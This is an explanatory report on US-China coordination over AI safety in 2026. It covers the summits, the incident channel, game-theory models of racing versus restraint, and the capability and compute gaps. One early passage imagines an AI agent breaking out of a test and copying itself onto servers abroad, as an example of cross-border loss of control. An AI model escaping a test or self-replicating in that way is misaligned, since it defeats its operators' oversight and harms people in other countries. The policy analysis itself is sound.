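# Conditions for Coordination Between States on AI Safety

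## What coordination would involve and where talks stand

Coordination between states on AI safety means that governments adjust how they handle the risks of artificial intelligence based on what other governments do. It ranges from officials sharing warnings to countries accepting binding limits on the systems they build. Most attention goes to the United States and China, because their companies build the strongest systems and their governments compete for the lead. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, and in September they agreed on a dialogue about AI and a line for warning each other of serious incidents. Neither has accepted a limit on what his country's developers may build.

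Much of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training one takes an enormous amount of compute, the processing power supplied by specialised chips in data centres. Arms-control specialists are interested in compute because it is physical. An inspector can count chips and meter electricity, whereas a finished model is a file that fits on a few disks.

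### Why one country's AI can harm another

When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model), people everywhere can download them, remove the safeguards and use the model against targets in any country. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a complaint of this kind in November 2026, telling the broadcaster CNBC that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

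Accidents can cross borders too. In the worst kind, called loss of control, an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or reverse. If an AI agent in a Californian data centre broke out of a test and copied itself onto rented servers in Shenzhen, Chinese engineers would have to clean up, although no Chinese regulator had a say in how the developer ran the test. Ordinary malware has already spread across borders in a similar way. In June 2017 attackers hid the NotPetya worm in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it soon crippled the Danish shipping firm Maersk and the American drug maker Merck as well.

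The engineers in Shenzhen might also be unable to tell a runaway American agent from an American attack. Treasury Secretary Bessent gave this as one reason for talking to Beijing. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a speech on 10 November in which he said he wanted the new dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

There is also an economic side to this. A government that makes its own companies slow down and test pays the whole cost of doing so, while foreigners enjoy part of the safety. Left to themselves, then, governments will probably buy less caution than would suit them all. (This doesn't apply to every harm from AI. If a benefits office wrongly rejects claims because of a faulty model, the victims live at home and can go to their own courts, and Washington and Beijing need not agree about it.)

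Within a country, the usual remedy for such a problem is a law enforced by courts and police, but there is no equivalent between countries. The United Nations Security Council can pass binding resolutions, but the United States and China can each veto them. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. A strong state can sometimes coerce a weak one through sanctions or trade restrictions, but that works much less well between powers as large as the United States and China. So an agreement between them has to be one that both prefer to keep, year after year.

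### Degrees of coordination

People who argue about "an AI agreement" often mean different things. The least demanding kind is an exchange of information. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, without giving up any warheads. The US-China incident channel is similar, an agreed line through which one government warns the other of a serious event involving AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, mentions the comparison with the Cold War "red telephone". Exchanging methods for testing models would also count.

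Governments can also act in parallel, each making rules for its own companies, perhaps after consulting the other, but with no obligation to it. For example, China recently added export controls on two more chemicals used to make fentanyl, and the White House welcomed the step, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). For AI, both countries might pass laws that require tests before release. Gilad Abiri's opinion piece in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposes that the next round of US-China talks cover what developers must do before they release a system.

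Reciprocal promises go further, since each side commits to something on the understanding that the other will too. In November 2024, Chinese President Xi Jinping and then US President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither offered the other a way to check compliance.

Under a verified limit, the parties check each other's compliance. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and inspectors from each country watched the other do it. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of having built a forbidden missile. For AI, a common suggestion is to cap the compute used in a single training run, with some way of confirming what the large data centres are doing. Verification means gathering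 evidence on whether a party keeps its commitments. Enforcement means responding when a party breaks them, and a treaty can have strong verification but weak enforcement, or the reverse.

Finally, a treaty can have its own institution, though frontier AI has no such body. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. Its staff take declarations from member states and inspect chemical plants, and in 2023 they confirmed that members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared. A permanent staff can also work through disputes about what a rule means and prepare changes to it, so members do not have to renegotiate the whole treaty whenever the science changes.

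Countries don't have to go through these forms in order, and a tighter one isn't always better. If both sides would secretly exceed a ceiling, a telephone line that they both answer is more useful.

### Four questions to put to any proposal

Whether a given form of coordination can work depends on four conditions, and it is easiest to put them as questions.

1. Does competition leave room for restraint? Each government has to be able to hold back without handing its rival an advantage it finds intolerable.
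2. Do the governments mean the same thing by safety? One may have runaway systems in mind, and another political unrest.
3. Can they write the rule, and rewrite it, as fast as the technology changes?
4. Would a violation come to light, and would it cost the violator anything?

The order of the questions matters because there is little point in designing inspections for a limit that neither side wants. The order isn't strict, though, because a government that trusts the inspections can accept more restraint than one that has to guess whether the other side is complying. A good answer to the fourth question can therefore improve the answer to the first.

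How much a proposal needs from each condition varies a great deal with its form:

| | Room for restraint | Shared meaning of safety | Speed | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information exchange | Little: nobody gives up a capability | Little: a rough list of what to report | Little: officials can revise the list themselves | Little: silence costs only trust |
| Reciprocal promise | Some: each side forgoes something | Some: both must read the words alike | Some: vague wording ages slowly | Little: each side watches the other by its own means |
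| Verified limit | Much: both accept a ceiling on something valuable | Much: both must measure the same thing | Much: a fixed ceiling goes stale as methods improve | Much: inspection, and an answer to cheating |

"Little" is still more than nothing. Two governments can open a line for AI incidents without agreeing on what an incident is, and then discover on the day that one of them didn't think the event worth a call. The September agreement has this weakness. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. (The design of such a channel comes up again later, under specific commitments.)

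### The US-China talks in 2026

The year's first summit, held in Beijing from 13 to 15 May, produced very little in writing on AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers Boeing aircraft, beef, rare earths and two new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) credited the meeting with helping to move AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the introduction to a forum of specialists, was more cautious, referring to the "uncertain promise" of the newly announced channels for consultation. The summit did produce a formula, a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability", and the Chinese foreign ministry later presented the AI dialogue as an integral part of it.

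In September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, American and Chinese officials discussed AI at a round of trade talks in the United States. China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had already held separate talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden. Xi visited from 23 to 25 September, and both governments published lists of results. AI is seventh of the eight items in the Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). In a separate line at the end, the two militaries agree to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

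*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both lists, which match almost clause for clause on AI. Each includes a dialogue for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. Washington calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while Beijing calls it the AI Dialogue. "Super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, though most writers on the subject reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

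The second difference is in the timing of the next exchange, which the White House promised "by November 2026" and the Chinese government promised "in November 2026". A video call between experts in October would have satisfied only the White House's wording.

In the ABC News story, the Associated Press found no major breakthroughs in the summit as a whole and called the Chinese statement light on details. The same story quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Both assessments can be right, since a channel may be useful without being a breakthrough. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

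It also matters which officials run the talks. On the American side, Treasury Secretary Bessent pressed for the channel, and on the Chinese side, the commerce ministry announced the first exchange as part of the trade consultations. Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* reports that on 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson suggested asking the department in charge. Attaching AI to the trade talks gives it regular meetings and the attention of people close to both presidents. It may also let disputes over tariffs or chips disrupt work on AI safety, though there is no evidence yet that a trade dispute has delayed the dialogue.

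Chinese officials have described a wider purpose for the talks than the September text does. Foreign minister Wang Yi said on 23 October that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). A ministry spokesperson had already said that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, with the American talks alongside it, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Bessent described more practical aims. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters that there had been technical-level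 conversations but nothing to announce, and that the talks were "still a work in progress", according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, for about an hour, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. This time the two sides' accounts differ on substance. Bessent told CNBC the next day that both leaders had agreed "that humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) carries the Chinese readout, which does not mention military decisions. In it, Xi calls for the two countries to guard against AI's security risks together and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", and Trump calls for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence.

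The two accounts are compatible. Xi's general words on human control could well cover an agreement about military decisions, and Beijing may have preferred not to publicize it. Still, a promise that one party describes and the other omits from its readout is hard to rely on.

Bessent's wording also shifts. In the AsiaOne report, the Treasury Secretary refers first to "any" military decisions, then to AI not being autonomous for "major" military actions, and then to a human being involved before any "major" operation begins. These versions differ widely. An air-defence system that picks its own targets makes military decisions every few seconds, but few officers would call one interception a major operation. It is also unclear whether "involved" means that a person decides, approves or merely watches. As of 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according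 to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

It is not known whether the dialogue session due in November took place, and neither government has confirmed that it was held or cancelled. On 24 November, five days after Shenzhen, Caixin still described it as set for that month, and neither the Chinese readout nor Bessent's remarks to CNBC mention a session or its results. The technical conversations that Rubio described may have been the exchange the White House meant by "by November".

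So far, the two countries have agreed to exchange information and, if Bessent's account is right, on one reciprocal promise. They have announced no limits on how capable companies' models may be or how much compute companies may use to train them. Neither country has offered to let the other verify anything, including the military promise, or named a penalty for breaking a promise. The two countries are still competing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent insisted in the interview about the military understanding that American laboratories must keep their lead. The two presidents expect to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They will also have tariffs to settle there, because their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness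 in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

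## Whether each government would prefer mutual restraint to a race

Neither the United States nor China has accepted a limit on its developers. Perhaps both governments would like a mutual limit, but each fears that the other would cheat. Or perhaps at least one of them would rather race, even if it were certain that its rival would comply. Inspections could ease the fear of cheating, but they wouldn't persuade a government that prefers to race to accept a limit.

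Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can distinguish these cases. Suppose two governments can each either race or hold back. Each government then faces four possible outcomes: both hold back, both race, it races alone, or it holds back alone. How it ranks them determines which game it is in.

### Three possible games

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
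|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone |
| Assurance game | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
| Deadlock | Race alone | Both race | Both hold back | Hold back alone |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each government does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing brings the best outcome if the rival holds back and avoids the worst if the rival races. So two rational governments both race, although both would prefer mutual restraint. A promise alone doesn't help, because each would gain by breaking it. Mutual restraint requires a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing.

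In an assurance game, a government still prefers to race if it expects the other to race, but it prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side gains by switching alone. Diplomats then have to convince each side that the other will hold back. Writers on AI also call this game a stag hunt, a trust dilemma or a coordination game.

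Deadlock is a different problem because the government prefers a race to mutual restraint. It may still attend talks, but it will refuse any limit that would constrain it, or sign one that it expects to evade. One such government is enough to make an agreement fail.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are fictional and only illustrate the method. Winning the AI contest is worth 1 to a government and losing is worth 0. A catastrophe is worth −L to each side, whoever causes it. The chance of catastrophe is 0.02 if both hold back, 0.15 if one races and 0.20 if both do. If there is no catastrophe, a lone racer wins with probability 0.9, and each side has an even chance if both race or both hold back.

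If both hold back, a government has a 0.98 chance of escaping catastrophe and then an even chance of winning. Its expected payoff is 0.98 × 0.5 − 0.02L, or 0.49 − 0.02L. The same arithmetic gives the other rows:

| Outcome | Expected payoff | L = 1 | L = 4 | L = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.49 − 0.02L | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Race alone | 0.765 − 0.15L | 0.615 | 0.165 | −0.435 |
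| Both race | 0.40 − 0.20L | 0.20 | −0.40 | −1.20 |
| Hold back alone | 0.085 − 0.15L | −0.065 | −0.515 | −1.115 |

If its rival holds back, a government does better by racing than by also holding back when 0.765 − 0.15L is greater than 0.49 − 0.02L, that is, when L is below about 2.1. If its rival races, the government does better by racing too than by holding back alone when 0.40 − 0.20L is greater than 0.085 − 0.15L, that is, when L is below 6.3. The government does better under mutual restraint than under mutual racing at every L.

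So the two governments are in a prisoner's dilemma when L is below about 2.1, and in an assurance game when it is between about 2.1 and 6.3. Above that, each government does best by holding back, whatever its rival does.

The three columns differ only in how bad governments think a catastrophe would be; the technology and the odds of an accident stay the same. Those odds are also beliefs, and a government that raised its estimate of the risk from racing would move in the same direction as one that came to see a catastrophe as worse. Calling the AI race a prisoner's dilemma is therefore a claim about how much danger governments see in it.

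Within the assurance range, a government's best choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to hold back. In the example, at L = 2.5, holding back is the better choice only if the government thinks there is at least a 79% chance that its rival will do the same. That threshold falls to 59% at L = 3 and 32% at L = 4, so a more frightened government can accept weaker assurances.

Deadlock can't arise here, because the two sides are evenly matched. But suppose one government expects to win a mutual race 70% of the time, and thinks that mutual restraint would let its rival catch up to even odds. Mutual racing now pays it 0.56 − 0.20L, which beats mutual restraint if L is below about 0.4. If it expects to win 90% of the time, the boundary rises to about 1.3. A government that thinks it is well ahead, and isn't very worried, has little reason to want a deal. (The next section looks at how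 large the American lead is.)

### Assumptions that change the answer

Economists and others have built many models of this kind. They disagree about which game the governments are playing, mostly because they differ on a few assumptions.

One is whether a second racer makes things more dangerous. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, modelled two countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added risk. Let x be the chance that a country which doesn't accelerate still arrives first against one that does. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

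(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and an assurance game when c is the larger. The left side is the gain from racing alone, that is, the extra chance of being first multiplied by what being first is worth. So despite the report's title, the prisoner's dilemma covers only part of the range.

In that model, racing remains the best response to a racing rival however large c is, because a single accelerating country already imposes the whole cost on both. In the worked example, however, a second racer raises the chance of catastrophe from 0.15 to 0.20. That increase is the only reason a sufficiently frightened government holds back alone. Without it, the game would remain an assurance game however large L became. Which assumption is right for AI is an open question, because a second rushed project adds another chance of an accident, but a single rushed project may be bad enough.

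The answer also depends on what restraint is assumed to lead to. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compares building superintelligence with not building it at all. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game once the probability of doom passes 10%. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Fear of losing to the other side does not change the threshold.

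That result follows from the model's set-up. When both sides pause, nobody ever wins, so a government facing a restrained rival has no defeat to fear. A real agreement might only slow the race, which would leave defeat possible, so an argument that a permanent halt would be stable doesn't carry over to a slower race. In the worked example, if losing is worth −1 instead of 0, the prisoner's dilemma extends to L of about 5.2 instead of 2.1.

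Some models leave the danger out of governments' preferences. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma in which each country's security is its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures the rivalry. Any country that pauses alone becomes less secure, so all race. The formula doesn't include catastrophe, so no amount of danger could make a government hold back. It also gives a prisoner's dilemma only if ψ is above 1. If ψ is below 1, two countries that advance equally both become more secure, and the game is a deadlock.

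Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the case for racing to build superintelligence also implies that the race is dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it raises the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the system. States that put survival first would take those risks into account, so on this view they face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint if it can trust the other to hold back. The argument depends on governments reasoning this way, and a government can believe in the military advantage without believing in the risk of losing control.

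### Repeated play

In practice, governments choose between restraint and racing repeatedly, not just once as assumed so far. A government that races this year can expect its rival to race next year, and that threat can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma.

Take the worked example at L = 1. Suppose each side holds back until it sees the other race, and from then on races forever. A cheat gains 0.145 in the first round (0.615 instead of 0.47) and then loses 0.27 in every later round (0.20 instead of 0.47). Let δ be the weight that a government gives to the next round compared with the present one. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, gives the exact condition for restraint to last:

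(1 − δ)G ≤ δv

Here G is the one-off gain from cheating and v is the loss per round once restraint has collapsed. With G = 0.145 and v = 0.27, restraint can last if δ is at least 0.35, which isn't a demanding requirement. But this assumes that each side always notices when the other cheats. If a government notices only half the time, δ has to be at least 0.52, and if it notices one time in ten, at least 0.84.

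The threat also works only if there is a later round in which to punish cheating. If both sides know which round is the last, neither can punish cheating in it, so both race then. Because both will race in the last round regardless, the threat can't deter cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

AI may make the problem worse, because a single round of racing could be enough to win for good. The loser could then never retaliate, and the governments would be back in the one-off game. Abraham and colleagues studied a version in which AGI has a fixed chance of arriving in each round. When the interim profits are the same whatever the countries do, restraint lasts if c is larger than the one-off temptation, (0.5 − x)(A − B), multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives in the current round. If that chance is 10%, the temptation shrinks to a tenth, because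 a country that cheats gets only one round's head start before its rival joins in, but if AGI is certain to arrive this round, the temptation doesn't shrink.

This suggests that governments would find restraint easier to maintain while the end of the race still looks far away. But the model favors restraint by assuming that a government that cheats loses its advantage as soon as its rival accelerates too. If a lead in AI compounds because better AI systems help build the next ones, a head start of one round could be worth much more.

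### Trading safety for speed

A developer can cut safety work a little at a time, so racing and holding back are crude categories. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the choice of how much to cut. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and otherwise there is a disaster.

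A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, and a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e = 1. μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking, so if μ is small, cutting safety is a very effective way to win.

When none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), where e is the enmity between teams, or full safety if μ/(en) is 1 or more. If μ = 1, two teams that are bitter enemies (e = 1) each choose 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, the chance is 80%. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, both choose full safety and the chance is zero. Reducing enmity lowers the risk in every version of the model.

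Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

The result on information is the strangest. With two bitter enemies and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows any capabilities. If each team knows its own, it is 33%, and if everyone knows everyone's, 42%. A leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners, and a team that knows it is weak can hope to win only by taking risks. (At low enmity and low μ, full public information is safer than private information, so secrecy isn't always better even here.)

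The teams in this model choose once and can't respond to what they learn, so its result doesn't show that the United States and China should hide their progress from each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite result with a model in which competitors can respond. Two firms continuously adjust their speed between zero and a maximum, while safety research advances at a constant rate g between those limits. When the more capable firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

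When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium but pacing is, meaning that two firms with equal capabilities advance at the speed of safety research, and a firm that pulls ahead eventually stops and waits. At intermediate levels of risk, either can occur, depending on what the firms expect of each other. Pacing is harder to sustain if new capabilities stay hidden until a firm deploys them, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

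The model also gives a rough idea of how dangerous racing must be before firms prefer restraint. When the firms start level, joint pacing is worth at least as much to them as joint racing once the effective hazard reaches (1 − g) times the rate at which both firms' profits grow when they race. If racing makes profits grow by 20% a year and safety research moves at half the top speed (g = 0.5), the break-even hazard is 10% a year. That is high, but these firms care only about profits, and a government that counted its citizens' lives would prefer restraint at a lower hazard. Fudenberg and Koh didn't model governments, but they think their results might apply to the United States and China.

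So the effect of openness probably depends on whether the parties have an arrangement to protect. Without one, learning that a rival is close behind gives a state reason to hurry, whereas parties to an arrangement need such information to notice cheating in time.

### The case against racing, even for the likely winner

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues against the view that a powerful state serves its own interests by racing to get AGI first. People who hold this view usually think that AGI is feasible soon and would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate everyone else. They also think that national security depends on who gets this advantage, and that rivals are racing or soon will be. Much of the paper grants these assumptions and argues that racing is still not worth the risk.

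Part of the case for restraint is that some risks would remain even if engineers learned to make AI do what its operators intend. A small group could use an obedient AGI to seize power. A country about to fall behind might start a preventive war. AI could also unsettle nuclear deterrence, for example by making it easier to find missile submarines. The remedies are mostly political, such as legislation or an understanding with the rival country, and governments can't speed these up at will.

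Supporters of racing reply that safety research needs advanced models to study, so slowing down would slow the research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a race gives researchers less time to learn from each generation of models before the next one replaces it. And much safety research consists of tests for dangerous abilities, which are of little use if competition keeps developers from stopping when a model fails one. This seems right, but AI itself might speed up safety research enough to compensate.

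A small lead in AI may not be enough for a state to dominate its rivals, and they could shrink a large one by stealing the model, copying its outputs or sabotaging data centres. Runaway acceleration, in which AI improves AI, might produce a larger lead, but it would also raise the chance that no human remains in control of the resulting systems.

To summarise the argument, they assign points to the four outcomes and revise them as they go:

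| Outcome for one side | Racers' view | After counting the risks | After doubting the prize | After adding deterrence and cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Race alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hold back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the order of these numbers matters. Counting the risks still leaves a prisoner's dilemma, as the second column shows. Doubts about the prize then make racing alone equal to mutual restraint. The game becomes an assurance game only when the payoff for mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of deterrence and cooperation. But those benefits arrive only if cooperation works, and the paper explicitly doesn't assess how likely that is.

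The case for mutual restraint could be stronger than its table shows. The table counts the risks only when both sides race, but a lone racer could also lose control of its system. In the worked example, the situation stops being a prisoner's dilemma because racing alone is dangerous. If that danger is serious, mutual restraint can have a higher payoff than racing alone, even without a bonus for cooperation.

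The paper argues that no state is certain to race, and that racing makes a rival more likely to do so. It takes no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. In support, it cited low government investment, researchers moving between countries and the publication of many leading models' weights, and concluded in 2025 that no AGI race was under way. That evidence was indirect and is now more than a year old. Since then, the United States has tightened chip restrictions again, and Treasury Secretary Bessent has insisted that American laboratories keep their lead.

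One alternative in the paper is deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure about it and more confident about cooperation backed by verification and penalties. Deterrence could give states more time, but better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers do without large data centres that are exposed to attack, and a mistaken strike on one could start a war.

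### Five conditions for a tragedy

Dasdan is more pessimistic. The "productivity" of the title refers to John Maynard Keynes's prediction in 1930 that people would work 15 hours a week within a century. Dasdan argues that firms turn productivity gains into more output instead of shorter hours because their competitors do the same, and that AI developers are caught in a similar trap. Such a "structural tragedy" has five conditions:

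- Independence: several actors each make their own decisions.
- Spillover: each can hold back or push ahead, and pushing ahead harms the others.
- Dominance: pushing ahead pays better whatever the others do.
- Collective loss: everyone would be better off if all held back than if all pushed ahead.
- Weak enforcement: there is no authority, reliable monitoring or credible commitment to hold an agreement together.

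Dominance and collective loss together guarantee that a universal race is the only stable outcome of a single round, and that everyone prefers universal restraint to it. A computer has checked the proofs. The version of 26 November 2026 drops an earlier claim that the race must persist over time, and instead treats persistence as a hypothesis.

Dasdan argues only informally that AI development meets the conditions. Racing is said to be dominant because it gives a developer an enormous advantage if its rivals hold back and keeps it from becoming obsolete if they don't. The argument for collective loss is that a catastrophe would hit the winner as well, so winning a hasty race could be worth less than nothing.

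These two arguments are in tension. If winning a hasty race is worth less than nothing, a developer whose rivals are holding back has no reason to start one, so racing is not a dominant strategy. For the game to be a prisoner's dilemma, the danger must be large enough that everyone regrets the race but small enough that each developer is still tempted to race. Such a range exists (L below 2.1 in the worked example), but citing the risk of extinction is a poor way to show that AI falls within it. Dasdan acknowledges that it is still an open question whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game.

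Dasdan names events that would count against the paper's argument, such as a voluntary, verifiable pause by major developers that lasted a year or more without any change in their incentives. Dasdan also cites the escalation of drone warfare in Ukraine, but only to illustrate competitive pressure. Russia and Ukraine had no agreement to limit drones, so the escalation isn't an example of one failing.

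A small example in the same paper, perhaps more useful for diplomats, has two unequal players. The first would cooperate if the second did, but the second prefers to defect whatever the first does. The only stable outcome is that both defect. The same happens in the worked example if one government has L = 4 and its rival has L = 1. The rival races regardless, and at L = 4 the first government's best response is to race too. Persuading only one government that AI is dangerous may therefore not lead to mutual restraint. If the first government's L rises to 7, it holds back, but its rival still races.

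*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) explores such inequalities more fully, using a model in which two states choose whether to pause work on superintelligence or to race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. The result depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about what it takes to build the technology. The four possible cases are mutual pausing, a forced race, an assurance game, and "subversion", in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. The pressure to race is greatest when the two states are nearly level. A smaller winner's advantage makes a joint pause easier, and so does moderate uncertainty about the technology, because neither side can then be confident that racing would succeed.

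*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, likewise finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to a series of AGI games could create conditions for cooperation. The agreement between these models is only weak evidence that governments would prefer mutual restraint, because restraint becomes attractive in almost any model that includes a large enough shared harm.

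### What the two governments seem to believe

If a government's preference depends on how dangerous it thinks AI is, we need evidence of what governments think. Roussel and colleagues argue that people now expect losing control of AI to do more harm than they used to. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, and polling in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter and later called for a prohibition on superintelligence. More importantly, the letter and polling are evidence of what experts and the American public think, and we can infer little from them about the views of Trump or Xi, who would have to agree to a limit.

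Their statements don't settle the question either. Xi has called for AI to remain under human control, which is compatible with any of the three games. Trump's reluctance to add guardrails, for fear of losing the American lead, would make equal sense in a prisoner's dilemma, where a unilateral limit helps the rival, and in a deadlock.

An offer of mutual limits could show whether a government is in a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock. A US president in a prisoner's dilemma would accept a limit that also bound China if the checks and penalties were good enough, while one in a deadlock would refuse it regardless. Neither government has publicly made the other such an offer.

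A government's preference may also differ from one limit to the next. In 2024 Biden and Xi could affirm human control over nuclear launch decisions because neither saw much to gain from delegating them to AI. The country ahead in AI would give up far more by accepting a cap on training compute. The two governments could therefore be in an assurance game over one limit and a deadlock over the other, so a negotiator has to assess each limit separately.

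## How strong the competitive pressure is and what can reduce it

In the worked example, a government's choice depended on its odds of winning, how much it minded losing, and how dangerous it thought racing was. Negotiators can estimate the odds from public data. For the other two, they have to rely mostly on what leaders say and do.

### The gap between the two countries

In publicly available models, the gap is about three months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best model with published weights was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, a score that Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached 93 days earlier. Anthropic's newest public model scored 368.

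Chinese developers have also been releasing models closer to the frontier. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when its weights came out in January 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. But this comparison covers only publicly available models, and companies in either country may have better ones they haven't released.

The gap looks wider in hacking. In July, British and American government testers gave the earlier Kimi K3 an overall score of 32.2% for cyberattack ability, against an average of 76.2% for top American models (Shen 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry gives that lag for the best open-weight model, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

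Chinese state media prefer to measure the gap in performance, which China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts at around 3%, the lowest on record. The percentage depends heavily on the scale (on Raschka's index it is about 8%), so a lag in months is easier to interpret. The lag could also grow again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one) could increase it to nine months.

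The United States is much further ahead in compute. Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate is rough, with a range equivalent to 36,000 to 141,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

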